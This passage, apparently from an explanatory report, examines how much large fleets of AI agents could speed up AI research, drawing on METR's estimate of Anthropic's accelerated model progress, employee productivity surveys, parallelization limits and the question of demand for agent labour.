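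The ceiling can rise, and how fast it rises determines what happens once AI can do AI research by itself. Many forecasters expect an "intelligence explosion" at that point, in which better AI produces better AI ever more quickly. Trammell distinguishes these cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the explosion happens as the usual models predict.
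- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth, research may speed up without continuing to accelerate.

He doesn't know which case applies, and says that researchers have barely studied the question.

Copies of one model may be especially likely to duplicate each other's work. Trammell points out that copies as clever as Einstein would still share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) similarly argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that developers should stop treating AI as a single individual if they want it to support groundbreaking work.

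There are also good reasons to expect large AI fleets to do better than human teams of the same size. New copies can start with everything earlier copies have learned, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell accepts that this could allow a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. He also expects developers to find ways to make copies more varied than people, and notes that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start rival companies.

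Speed helps with work that can't run in parallel. If a project takes 100 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting for experiments, agents that think 50 times as fast can finish it in 102 days instead of 200. Adding slower agents instead might not shorten the project at all. The waiting still takes 100 days, so even infinitely fast agents could only halve the total.

A developer could also concentrate its agents on AI research, a field with at most tens of thousands of human researchers today. One percent of the agents that could run on the chips shipped through 2027 would be 330,000 to 1.7 million. Even if these agents accomplished far less than the same number of people would, they could still do more than all the human researchers. However, they would also need chips for their experiments, and OpenAI expects computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

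The best evidence so far on whether AI speeds up research comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes its 5 November report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The report estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

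This is strong evidence against the view that AI agents add little to research, but weaker evidence that millions of them would add much more, because people were still in charge. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI had helped mainly as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

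METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this. It also warns that its measure of progress covers tasks that are easy to check, and may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. McCandlish says publishing the details could have helped other companies go faster.

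Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity gains. Those using the best internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, it criticised the sample size and question wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

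Even if the employees were right, a 12-fold gain for individuals might only double the company's progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double, and considers the roughly 40 times implied by Anthropic's own estimate far too high. If progress rises by the same factor each time researchers' speed doubles, these two figures imply that a 12-fold gain in their speed would make overall progress 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast.

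### Is there enough work for them?

Customers also have to want the work. Li and Bye say the key uncertainty is whether demand will grow fast enough to justify the investment in chips, or whether there will be a glut of agents.

The amount of suitable work depends heavily on coverage. By caseymilkweed's figure, there are 1 billion knowledge workers worldwide. Agents that could do 10% of their work would replace the hours of 100 million people, which is below the low end of Li and Bye's range. Agents that could do 60% would replace the hours of 600 million, nearly enough to occupy the whole fleet. Jobs outside knowledge work would add some suitable work, but an agent can only help plan a repair or a medical treatment that someone else has to carry out.

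Some work also depends on people's judgement about what to do. OpenAI's researchers use agents far more than most people do, but high-level planning is still a minimal share of what those agents write. People set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

But the amount of work isn't fixed. People ask for more of it when it gets cheaper, and Epoch AI's study of a possible compute crunch found demand for tokens growing much faster than supply. The new work may be worth less than the old, however. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because asking how much time it saved could give a different answer. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise take days, but that nobody would have thought worth days of work. A count of working hours would treat the agent as having replaced a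 person for days, although its work was worth much less.

AI companies could also use any agents they can't sell. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026, the number of chips allotted to training and experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. The episode was brief and OpenAI was short of computing power, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a real glut. But it suggests that companies would use unsold computing power for more research before leaving chips idle. The value of the extra agents would then depend on how many researchers can usefully work at once.
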